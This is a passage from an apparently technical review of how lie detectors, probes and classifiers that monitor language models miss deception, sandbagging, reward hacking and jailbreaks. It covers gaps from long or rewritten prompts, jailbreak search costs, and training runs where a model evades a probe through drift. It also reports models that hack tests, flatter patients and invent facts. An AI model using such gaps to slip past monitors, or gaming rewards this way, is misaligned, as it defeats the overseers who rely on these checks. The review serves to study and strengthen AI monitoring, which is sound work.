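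If a single feature is the whole detector, an absorption gap meets most of the conditions for exploitation. The missed input is easy to produce, since anyone can write the word "short". If a deception feature had a similar gap for, say, fake invoices, the fraud would escape detection and work just as well. The main protection is that an outsider would struggle to guess where the gap is. That protection is weaker when the autoencoder is public, as the ones for Gemma are, because an attacker can run it and look for words on which the general feature doesn't fire. It also does little against a model in training, because some of the model's answers may already fall in the gap without any guessing.

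### Lies that come from fine-tuning

Plain probes avoid absorption but still miss cases, and which ones they miss depends on their training examples. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) describes earlier work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which probes trained to tell true statements from false ones misclassified the negations of statements from their own training data.

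A test can also hide a gap if it contains the same accidental pattern as the training data. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues examined detectors of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The detectors caught 89% of the sandbagging when the evaluation mixed texts from different models, but 2% when all the texts came from the same model, because they had learned to tell the models apart. These detectors classify a numerical summary of the text rather than activations, but a probe could pick up an accidental difference in the same way.

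*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, compares four lie detectors. The Apollo probe uses Apollo Research's pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the model's activations when it answers yes or no to a question such as "did you lie in the last message?". The third detector uses the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The fourth is a judge, a separate language model that reads the monitored model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering).

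Their first test used 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. Prompts told the models to be honest or to lie about trivia questions they had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models.

The second test used 13 model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a problem. One fabricates citations on AI safety, and another does badly on maths questions in English. Cooney and colleagues made them by writing a prompt that described the hidden behavior, collecting answers under that prompt, and training the model to give such answers without the prompt. Each organism denies the behavior when asked about it.

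A false denial is a lie only if the model believes otherwise, so the researchers kept only answers whose chain of thought showed the belief. They also checked whether some of the beliefs carried over to other tasks. For example, an organism that secretly believes its user is a woman should use feminine forms when it translates the user's sentence into French. The gender organisms built on the newer of two base models acted on the trained belief in 78% of such cases.

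The three detectors that don't read the chain of thought did much worse on the organisms than on prompted lies. The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of honest answers that the detector doesn't flag. Guessing at random would score 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, organisms |
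|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge reached 0.82 on the organisms, partly because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the chain of thought.

Cooney and colleagues set the thresholds of the three detectors in the table so that each flagged 1% of ordinary answers. If the Apollo probe also flagged 1% of honest answers in these tests, its balanced accuracy would mean it caught about 71% of prompted lies and 5% of the organisms' lies. Its AUROC of 0.75 on the organisms shows that part of this gap comes from the strict threshold.

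The type of lie and the fine-tuning could both explain the drop, so the researchers tested them separately. They gave models the gender organisms' instructions as a prompt, which produced the same type of lie without fine-tuning. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions stayed near chance, so the type of lie is enough to make them fail. The Did-You-Lie probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop on the organisms. The researchers fitted a new probe to each organism, so an outdated probe can't explain this drop.

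Nothing in this fine-tuning rewarded a low detector score, yet the detectors had low recall on the organisms after training on roughly 2,000 synthetic questions and some ordinary trivia. Training that did reward a low score might therefore produce the same result quickly. The experiment can't confirm this, because the researchers put the lies into the training data. A model that learns to lie through reinforcement learning may represent lying differently, and Cooney and colleagues name training organisms against the detectors as an important next step.

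### Larger probes and the same organisms

Four months later, researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, detected most of these hidden goals with larger probes. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and trained the probes on 152,980 of them. Half of the transcripts collected contain a statement that the model should know to be false. In most cases the falsehood contradicts something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact, so the label doesn't depend on which model the probe reads.

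Their axial probe is a small transformer that combines activations from six layers and from all tokens of the last exchange. The monitor adds a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and fills in the answer itself, once as "Yes" and once as "No", so the monitored model can't avoid the question or choose the wording of its answer. The result is the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers.

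Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on eight organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. On five of the eight, the axial probe separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997. It reached 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender organisms and only 0.63 on the maths sandbagger. The Did-You-Lie probe's median had been 0.75, but that figure also covers organisms built on an older model.

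A much simpler method did about as well as the axial probe. It compares how likely the model is to admit or deny a lie in reply to the added question, and its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. The low recall in the earlier study therefore came largely from the particular detectors used, and the model still carried the information they missed. Researchers at Anthropic describe another hypothesis for such failures, that detectors learn the wrong features from lies the monitored model didn't write. The FAR.AI results count against this as a general explanation, since nearly all of the training text came from sources other than the monitored model.

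The detector may not really have missed the maths sandbagger. Hollinsworth and colleagues present evidence that the model doesn't necessarily believe it has the hidden goal when asked about it without a maths problem present. When they added an example of the hidden behavior to the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

They built the eighth organism to study this dependence on context. When its system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about computer chips toward a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs and denies doing so. When the prompt describes a free-tier user, it behaves like the original model. At a 2% false positive rate, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and 2% of the same denials to free-tier users.

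One line in the system prompt is enough to put the model in the free tier. But the model doesn't promote Bird Labs there, so an adversary who wants that promotion gains nothing by staying in the free tier. The gap matters more in an audit. An auditor who questions the model only as a free user could conclude that it has no hidden goal, while enterprise customers still get biased advice. An adversary can exploit the gap if they can influence which tier the auditor tests.

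The same study tested the probes on agents carrying out long computer tasks from two collections, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. Some agents also had instructions to complete a hidden side task. The strongest probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, slightly above the 0.977 and 0.976 of the best monitors that read only the agent's actions. The difference was larger at a strict threshold. At a 1% false positive rate for both, one probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a text monitor did.

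Recall was weakest on small models, where the choice of question also mattered most. Changing the question moved the AUROC by up to 0.33 on a model with 2 billion parameters, but by at most 0.06 on models of the same family with 9 billion or more. The type of probe also mattered on Kimi K3, a large Chinese model. Averaged linear probes reached 0.89 on SHADE-Arena, and the probes that read across many tokens and layers reached 0.98.

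These figures are somewhat optimistic for deployment. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the thresholds on the test episodes, which nobody can do with future traffic. In BashArena's long episodes, they also had to ask specifically about a hidden side task to keep false alarms down, and people running a real monitor may not know what to ask about. The agents followed instructions to misbehave, but no training rewarded them for a low probe score.

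Most of the FIBS training transcripts are also simpler than real deployments. FAR.AI addressed this in November with *SynthDeception* (2026), a synthetic dataset of more realistic agent scenarios from several domains. It is meant for training new probes and for testing how the FIBS probes perform as models get larger. If performance varies between domains, the results would give developers a more concrete list of places to check than a single average.

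### Reward hacking

Lie detectors depend on the model representing something as false. A detector of reward hacking needs a different signal, because a model can cheat on a task without making any false statement. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (Goodfire, 2026) found such a signal, a direction in the model's activations, by comparing average activations on simple synthetic code examples. To check what the direction meant, the researchers looked for internet texts that activated it strongly. One described computer makers who design processors to do well on speed tests but not in normal use. Another described a program that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into maps and back, but cheated by hiding information in the maps.

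Neither text resembles the synthetic code, which suggests that the direction tracks the idea of gaming a measure rather than a quirk of programming. Goodfire reports that probes for this signal generalize well beyond their training data and catch hacks that chain-of-thought monitors miss. But if the signal depends on the model recognizing that it is cheating, the probe may miss shortcuts that the model treats as legitimate. For example, Goodfire counts copying a solution from memory as reward hacking when the instructions say to solve the problem, but a model might do that without representing it as cheating.

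Training could easily reach a region where the probe's recall is low, because reward hacking is common. Goodfire found it in 50% to 96% of runs across three leading open models and three agent benchmarks. Suppose that half of a model's answers are hacks and 1% of those hacks fall in the low-recall region. A training batch of 256 answers has a 72% chance of containing at least one of these. If only one answer in 2,000 were a hack, the chance would be about 0.1%.

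### From low recall to exploitability

A test without an adversary measures recall on the cases its designers collected, in the proportions they happened to collect. It can easily leave out a small region of bad cases. If a region holds 0.1% of bad cases, a random sample of 1,000 bad cases has a 37% chance of containing none from it, and one or two would be too few to estimate recall there. A training run that produced 100,000 bad answers in the same proportions would include about 100 from that region.

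Finding a region of low recall doesn't show whether an optimizer would move there. The Bird Labs organism has a region with 2% recall but nothing to gain there. An optimizer could favor a region with 80% recall if the bad behavior works better there and the penalty for each alarm is small.

A gap can be dangerous even if the cases in it got there by accident. Ordinary users paste long reports into chatbots without trying to evade anything, but an attacker can do the same, and Google's mean-pooled probe missed nearly all attacks in very long prompts. Accidental misses show that reaching the gap takes no special skill. An attacker who can see which requests got through can also use them to find the gap.

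## Tests with outside attackers against a fixed detector

Researchers have to test the same detectors on both ordinary and hostile prompts to learn whether closing an accidental gap also stops an outside attacker. Kramár and colleagues ran this test on the probes they built for Gemini.

### What the Gemini tests contained

The probes read one layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. They score only the prompt, not the reply. Of the 3,175 training examples, 41 were attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, and the rest were short. The researchers set each probe's threshold on a validation set of only short prompts.

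The test set was much more varied. It included multi-turn attacks, very long prompts made up mostly of harmless code, known jailbreaks (published techniques for getting around a model's safeguards) and short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The training and validation data contained no long prompts, jailbreaks or stories, except that one probe was trained on long prompts for comparison. The researchers also removed 1,711 of 2,147 long attacks because the requests inside them matched short ones in the training data. Otherwise, a probe might have done well on long prompts because it had already been trained on the same requests.

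Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold to minimize a weighted average of its error rates on the validation set. They weight false alarms on ordinary traffic at 50, missed attacks at 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks at 2. They weight ordinary traffic so heavily because real attacks are rare, and they accept that the probe will sometimes flag a student who asks how a famous breach happened.

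These weights partly determine how large the blind spots are. In an earlier version of the work, missed attacks had a weight of 1, and the design that the researchers eventually selected flagged 0.21% of short ordinary prompts instead of 0.7%. But it missed 69.61% of the rewritten attacks instead of 42.46%, and 39.38% of the multi-turn attacks instead of 26.25%. A developer who can tolerate very few false alarms will have larger blind spots with any design.

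### Which gaps a better design closes

The table gives the percentage of attacks that six detectors missed. Its last column gives the percentage of long harmless prompts that they flagged.

| Detector | Short | Long | Multi-turn | Known jailbreaks | Rewritten | Long harmless, flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe, mean-pooled | 13.69 | 99.13 | 63.32 | 70.48 | 47.56 | 0.5 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.37 | 1.73 | 5.41 | 2.95 | 14.15 | 13.55 |
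| Attention probe | 9.98 | 87.88 | 35.91 | 2.40 | 43.39 | 0.0 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40 | 1.34 | 29.34 | 3.33 | 35.50 | 1.17 |
| Selected probe | 8.58 | 3.03 | 26.25 | 2.41 | 42.46 | 1.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.58 | 6.06 | 13.51 | 8.74 | 20.65 | 0.7 |

The mean-pooled linear probe does only somewhat worse than the others on short attacks, but it misses nearly all the long ones because it averages over the whole prompt. The selected probe avoids this by computing a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and taking the highest, so text elsewhere in the prompt can't pull the score down. It missed 3.03% of long attacks, although it was trained only on short prompts.

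The attention probe, which has no windows, missed 87.88% of long attacks but did about as well as the selected probe on short attacks, known jailbreaks and rewritten prompts. This suggests that the windows mainly helped with long attacks. Training an attention probe on long prompts also closed the long-context gap, but took 22 times as much compute. The developers could identify the cause of this gap, so they could fix it by changing either the probe's design or its training data.

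Rewritten attacks were much harder to detect. The selected probe missed 42.46% of them, and the mean-pooled linear probe missed 47.56%. The test included 431 rewritten prompts, which gives each figure a margin of error of nearly five points, so the selected probe may be hardly any better here. Kramár and colleagues suspect that labelling errors explain some of the misses in their tests, but they still conclude that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defense.

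The table's result for the second linear probe seems to contradict this. That probe is trained in the same way as the first, but its score is the highest value of a moving average over the tokens. It missed only 14.15% of rewritten attacks, but it flagged 13.55% of long harmless prompts and 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Another probe, which relied on maxima, missed just 3.94% of rewritten attacks and flagged 70.49% of those harmless conversations. These probes caught more attacks partly by flagging far more inputs of every kind, which would make them unusable as the only safeguard on a public service.

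Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to look for misuse in the prompt text, missed 20.65% of rewritten attacks. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 33.87%, although it had written those prompts itself. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from the prompts and isn't specific to detectors that read activations. A harmful cybersecurity request can look very much like legitimate work.

Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model that judges only the prompts on which the probe is uncertain. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash for 8% of prompts gave a lower overall error than either detector alone, although the error bars are wide. This arrangement can't fix every blind spot of the probe, because an attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless never reaches the language model.

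The overall error also hides gaps, as averages did in the medical examples. The attention probe misses nearly nine in ten long attacks, yet its weighted error across all the tests was 3.53%, less than one percentage point above the selected probe's 2.64%.

### One rewrite or a longer search

An attacker can use a failed attempt to improve the next one. To measure how much this helps, Kramár and colleagues ran each of 100 short attacks 20 times independently, with up to ten rounds per run. After every round, the attacking model received feedback on whether its prompt had got past the monitor and whether Gemini's response was harmful.

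They compared this with an attacker who ignores the feedback and starts afresh each time, and estimated that attacker's chances from the first rounds. For example, if four of an attack's 20 first rounds succeeded, ten fresh attempts would have an 89% chance of at least one success. Across the 100 attacks, fresh attempts did better in total than the learning attacker for every number of rounds above one. If anything, the estimate favors the learning attacker. Each further increase in a single attempt's success rate adds less to the chance of success over several attempts, so random error from using only 20 runs makes the estimate for fresh attempts slightly too low on average.

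An automated search for better instructions raised the attacking model's first-round success rate from 20% to 26%, but feedback still didn't help. When the attacker also received successful and failed prompts from other runs, it did better than fresh attempts, but only by a negligible margin.

This is weak evidence that the detector resists search. An attacker that succeeds once in every four or five attempts has little need to learn. The attacking model may also have been poor at using feedback, or a yes or no after each round may have been too little information. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. But it does show that the gap for rewritten prompts is broad enough to find by repeated guessing, so hiding the detector's score from users would give little protection.

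Learning from feedback seems to matter more to attackers once developers have fixed the easy weaknesses. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) ran four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, and three judge models voted on every apparent success. Disguises that didn't adapt to the model's answers had almost stopped working. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted over repeated attempts. The study tested each model as a whole, including its trained refusals, so the result doesn't show the effect of a detector alone.

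*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey et al., 2024) reports the most damaging result for internal detectors, in which attacks reduced recall from 100% to 0%. Some detector designs held up better, and evasion reduced performance on a complex task.

### A probe as part of a larger defense

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic defense in which attackers face a probe and a second detector together. It protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model is answering. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, also scores the exchange. The final score is a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe's score and 45% on the classifier's.

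For a month, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. The first threshold can be this low because crossing it only triggers more computation. A low threshold flags more attacks, so fewer can escape without reaching the second classifier.

The combination also helps because the two detectors make different mistakes. The probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other, on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attempts to break Anthropic's safeguards. A prompt that one detector misses is therefore less likely to get past the other. On the same recordings, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe alone when it read every layer of the model, and more succeeded when it read fewer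 layers. But the attacks were recorded beforehand, so the attackers could not adapt to the probe.

Anthropic then paid people to attack the complete system, with rewards of up to $35,000. Participants had to find one method to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues count a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it works on more than five of the eight, with answers at least half as detailed as those of a model without safeguards. They had tested three earlier systems in much the same way.

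| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two stages, no probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Two stages, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system and found one high-risk vulnerability, a rate of about 0.6 per thousand hours. The person who found it reported spending 30 hours on it. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions.

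The ranking of the four systems is less certain than the table suggests. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. At the rate of the two-stage system without a probe, that chance would be 48%. The counts are too small to show that adding the probe made the system harder to break. They do show that the version with a probe held up well while using about an eighth of the computation of the version without one. The comparison is also weaker because the systems protected different models, and Anthropic changed the rewards and four of the eight questions over the course of the tests.

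Anthropic's figure of one vulnerability in 198,000 queries can't be compared directly with Google's 42% miss rate on rewritten prompts. Google's test counts each prompt that gets past a probe, while Anthropic's counts a method only if it works on at least six of eight questions and produces detailed answers. A method with an independent 40% chance on each question would reach six only 5% of the time. Success on one question probably makes success on the next more likely, so the true figure is probably higher. Anthropic's system also reads the model's reply, and its test uses weapons questions, which overlap less with everyday work than Google's computer security questions do.

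Evading a detector sometimes makes the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions while making it answer in the form required by each of two methods that had worked against the oldest system. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one method and to 32.3% with the other. The researchers expect that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

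### Search effort as a measure

The time it takes to find a gap roughly indicates who could exploit it. Almost anyone could find a gap that takes ten minutes, while one that takes 30 hours of skilled work is beyond most casual users but not a determined group. Anthropic uses the same idea in a draft severity scale for jailbreaks, where one of four criteria is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

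Testers at the UK AI Security Institute have recorded for several years how long it takes to get past AI systems' safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known method that got the first system to answer a wide range of requests about biological misuse. Achieving the same with the second system took more than seven hours and required a new method. The institute has found such universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

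Search times also differ within a single model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Developers often build extra monitors for only one subject, so attackers face weaker defenses on other subjects. A single figure for the whole model would hide this difference, just as average recall hides a blind spot.

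Some more recent attacks have still succeeded within hours. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. The security company Penligent reports, based on OpenAI's documentation, that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of GPT-5.6's pre-launch testing, some within hours. OpenAI patched those specific jailbreaks before release, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

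Attackers in these tests had to defeat the model's training to refuse as well as any detectors around it. A search time of seven hours might reflect a good detector, a model that refuses well, or both. It is therefore only an upper limit on the time needed to get past the detector alone. To measure the detector's effect, researchers would need to test the same model with and without it.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated what it costs to find working attacks. They assembled attacks from 67 known building blocks and tried 1,000 random combinations on each of four models. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five fields. They found 63 universal combinations on Grok 4.5, at an estimated average cost of $58 each, and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $278 each. They found none on Claude Fable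 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the same study, the success rate depended strongly on who was searching. When experts chose the combinations, 385 of 500 (77%) were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 of 500 (46%) on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% for the random search. The experts mostly hit the same weak points as the random search, but far more reliably. A random search can therefore show where a defense is weak while greatly understating how weak it is there.

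Measurements of how much effort an attack takes also go out of date. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a program can do the searching, the hours a person would need are a weaker guide to who can find the gap. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, others can copy it without searching, at least until the developer blocks it.

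### What a failed search proves

A search for gaps can fail because the detector has none within the search's reach or because the search is poor, and the result looks the same either way. A failure should reassure a developer more if the search was likely to find a gap that existed. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a detector has a serious gap. If a search that would find such a gap 90% of the time fails, the chance drops to about 9%. If the search would find it only 10% of the time, the chance is still about 47%.

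When *N* independent attempts all fail, a success rate above about 3/*N* is implausible, because at that rate all *N* would fail only about 5% of the time. For the 1,000 random combinations that failed against Claude Fable 5, this puts an upper limit of about 0.3% on the success rate. More failed attempts would lower the limit, but it would still apply only to random combinations of those 67 building blocks. It doesn't cover methods that adapt to a model's responses, which Timm and colleagues deliberately left out.

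Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6, and estimated that an attacker using their method would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one. The accompanying announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), warns that this is "not a certificate of safety". The institute's experts had found universal jailbreaks in every round before the model's launch. OpenAI's fixes might explain part of the difference, but so might the experts' stronger search.

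In a clearer example from Anthropic's tests, participants in the reward program made 569,000 queries to the two-stage system without a probe and found no method that worked on all eight questions. Expert attackers outside the program then found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The program's result reflected what its participants could do, but it was weak evidence that no gap existed. The system with a probe has passed the same kind of test, but with only about a third as many queries.

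Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* that the miss rate of a text-reading monitor supervising AI agents also rose, from at most 0.5% to as much as 23%, when researchers prepared the attacks better.

Doing more of a weak kind of search may not help much either. OpenAI used over 700,000 graphics-processor hours to search for jailbreaks automatically, according to the news site Forkast, while the institute's experts developed some of their jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours. Processor hours and expert hours don't convert into each other, so a large total of one is weak evidence of what the other would find.

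A failed search is stronger evidence of robustness if the same search has succeeded against a comparable defense with a known gap. The combinations that failed against Claude Fable 5 broke two other models, so the tools did work. Developers of an internal detector could run a much more specific check by giving the same attackers, with the same budget and feedback, a mean-pooled linear probe that misses nearly all long attacks. If the attackers didn't find that gap, their failure against a better probe would be little evidence that the better probe has no gaps. If they did find it, the developers would know that the search can find at least one real blind spot, though only in a model whose weights stay fixed.

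## A controlled comparison of random and systematic misses

Wong and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether the pattern of a detector's misses, apart from their number, matters when a model's weights change during training. They trained the same model against real detectors, whose misses follow patterns, and against simulated ones built to miss at random.

### Three tasks with known loopholes

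The model was Qwen3-4B, which has four billion parameters and in these experiments answered without writing out its reasoning first. Training lasted 400 steps on two of the tasks and 200 on the third. Because the model found the loopholes earlier in some runs than in others, the researchers repeated every condition with ten random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training problems.

The main task was the programming task where a loophole let the model overwrite the tests. Before training, the model solved about 20% of the 992 training problems. It earned half a point for code that compiled and three more points for passing the tests.

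In the medical task, the model answered patients' questions from an online forum. The researchers added a leading question to each, and half of these suggested a wrong diagnosis. An answer earned one point for agreeing with a physician's reference answer, or half a point for being wrong in the way the patient had suggested. The hack was to agree with the patient. In the third task, the model wrote one-paragraph biographies and earned points for detail, accuracy and quality. Detail counted double, so inventing facts raised the total score. Without a detector, training raised the detail score from 0.30 to 0.96 and lowered the accuracy score from 0.23 to 0.11.

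Nobody prompted the model to cheat or trained it on examples of cheating, so the hacks arose much as they might in ordinary training. But the researchers knew each loophole in advance and could label every answer, which developers usually can't do.

### Real and simulated detectors

The real detectors were a probe and a judge. For the programming task, Wong and colleagues trained the probe on examples of deception from unrelated tasks. The judge, a much larger language model called Qwen3 235B, read the answers. Its instructions described reward hacking in general but didn't mention the loophole. The researchers set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of harmless validation examples. A flagged answer lost three points, the most it could earn by passing the tests.

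The probe's threshold came from its own validation data and didn't carry over exactly to programming answers. On labelled programming answers, the probe flagged 51% of hacks and 9.6% of harmless answers. The judge, whose threshold came from programming answers, flagged 67.3% of hacks and 3.5% of harmless answers.

Each simulated detector outputs the true label but flips it at random in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases, which makes it 90%, 70% or 50% accurate. The 90% accurate version flags nine in ten hacks and one in ten harmless answers.

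Neither real detector gave much protection, and the model still learned to hack in most runs. With the loophole closed, a model trained against the judge solved slightly more problems than before training, and one trained against the probe solved slightly fewer. On the labelled answers, the probe was 76% accurate and the judge 86%. The simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat real detectors of equal or higher accuracy, both at suppressing hacking and at improving the model's programming.

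### Is the pattern of errors the only difference?

Wong and colleagues explain the success of the 90% detector by comparing expected rewards, which were higher for an honest attempt than for a successful hack. A successful hack earns 3.5 points if the detector misses it and 0.5 if the detector flags it, so its average reward is 0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8. When hacking typically took off, the model solved about 35% of problems honestly, so an honest attempt earned an average of 0.35 × 3.5 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 1.55 before penalties. False alarms on a tenth of attempts reduced that to 1.25.

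The same calculation for the other detectors makes the comparison less clear. The rows for the probe and the judge show what the model would earn if these detectors made errors at random, at the rates measured on labelled answers.

| Detector | Hacks flagged | Honest attempts flagged | Expected reward for hacking | Expected reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 0% | 3.50 | 1.55 |
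| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Simulated, 50% accurate | 50% | 50% | 2.00 | 0.05 |
| Judge's rates, random errors | 67.3% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe's rates, random errors | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

For a model that solves 35% of problems, honest attempts have a higher expected reward than hacks only with the 90% detector. With a three-point penalty, an honest attempt is better when the model's chance of solving the problem exceeds one minus the detector's Youden's index (recall minus false positive rate). That threshold is 20% for the 90% detector, 36% for the judge and 59% for the probe. The model would therefore have a reason to hack against either real detector even if the detector's misses were random. The fact that the real detectors failed and did worse than the 90% detector doesn't by itself show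 that the model exploited systematic misses.

The 70% detector is a fairer comparison. By this calculation, hacking scores 0.75 points more than honesty against the 70% detector, a similar 0.71 more against a detector with the probe's error rates, and only 0.04 more against one with the judge's. If only error rates mattered, the judge should have done clearly better than the 70% detector. It did no better, which is evidence that the pattern of its errors made it less effective.

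Two of the judges that Wong and colleagues tried were even more closely matched. Before training, Qwen3 235B and the more capable GLM 5.1 had nearly identical recall (67.3% and 67.0%) and false positive rates (3.5% and 4.2%) on the programming answers. After training against GLM 5.1, the model solved 19.4% of test problems with the loophole closed, compared with 12.7% after training against Qwen3 235B. The more capable judges also tended to lose less accuracy during training. Error rates measured beforehand can't explain this difference, though the comparison covers only a few judges. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) similarly reports that some models trained to classify mathematical answers more accurately were easier to hack during reinforcement learning.

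The simulated detectors also worked from the true labels, which no real detector can do, so nothing the model wrote or computed could lower their recall. A real probe can lose recall through semantic or representation evasion. The experiment therefore compares random misses with the combined effect of the probe's original pattern of misses and its loss of recall, so it can't show how much damage the original pattern did by itself.

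### Which kind of evasion came first

To separate the two effects, Wong and colleagues used the probe to score the same answers on both the original model's activations and the trained model's. A hack that scores low on the original model's activations counts as semantic evasion. Representation drift is the trained model's score minus the original model's. For example, a hack that scores 0.60 on the original model's activations and 0.36 on the trained model's has a drift of −0.24, which takes it below the programming probe's threshold of 0.48.

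In every run with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came first, and representation drift appeared only after hacking had become the dominant behavior. A developer who tested only the final model would find both but couldn't tell which had let the hack spread. In these runs, hacking took hold through gaps that existed before training, so a developer could in principle have found them in advance.

This order doesn't hold when the detector stops the hacking. In one run, Wong and colleagues used a lower threshold, and the probe at first flagged about 60% of the answers in training. All of these were false alarms, because the model never began to hack. Training gradually reduced the alarms to almost none, and drift reached about −0.2. When the researchers then tested the probe on stored hacks from other runs, its recall had fallen from 89% to 48%.

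The penalties for false alarms had thus created a new blind spot for real hacks. It wasn't visible in the model's answers because the model wasn't hacking. If the model had found the loophole later, the probe would probably have missed many of the hacks. This was a single run, but it is a reason for developers to measure drift even when training appears to have gone well.

The drift was mostly local. The researchers had trained probes on five of the model's 36 layers but used only the one at layer 22 to penalize the model. Scores fell substantially at layer 22 and somewhat at layer 18, didn't fall at layer 9, and rose slightly at layers 27 and 35. A probe on a layer that doesn't affect the reward might therefore reveal that the probe used for the penalty has stopped working.

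### Probes trained on the same hack

A probe trained on deception in general might miss a hack because its training data contained no examples of it. Wong and colleagues therefore trained another probe on answers from three earlier runs in which the model had learned to overwrite the tests. On held-out answers, this in-domain probe had a recall of 92% and an AUROC of 0.983.

They used it in new runs with the same three seeds, then in runs with seven new ones, and it suppressed hacking in both groups. Average drift was 0.0 with the original seeds (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.01) and −0.32 with the new ones (−0.36 to −0.27). The drift with new seeds was about as large as with the general deception probe, which averaged −0.24. Changing the seeds was enough to bring the drift back, even though the task and the loophole stayed the same.

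Wong and colleagues infer that a probe has to match the behavior in a particular run very closely to prevent evasion. This would be impractical in most large training projects, because developers would have to let each run go wrong once to collect examples. However, the evidence for complete protection comes from only three seeds, and the experiments with this probe used easier problems, some of which overlapped with its training data.

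Easier problems reduce hacking even without a detector. The model hacked in all ten unmonitored runs on the standard problems, but in only six of ten on the easiest set, where its initial solve rate was 49%. One likely reason is that when most of the 16 answers to a problem are correct, a hack earns no more reward than they do, so GRPO reinforces it only weakly. The in-domain probe's success at suppressing hacking may therefore be partly due to the choice of problems. The difference in drift between old and new seeds is harder to explain this way, since both groups used the same problems.

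### Larger penalties and dropped answers

Wong and colleagues also tried penalties half and twice as large as the standard one. With half the penalty, a flagged hack still earns 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 points, more than the 1.55 that an honest attempt earns on average. At that solve rate, even a detector with perfect recall couldn't make honest attempts score higher than hacks. As expected, small penalties did nothing to reduce hacking, because the model could gain from it without evading the detector.

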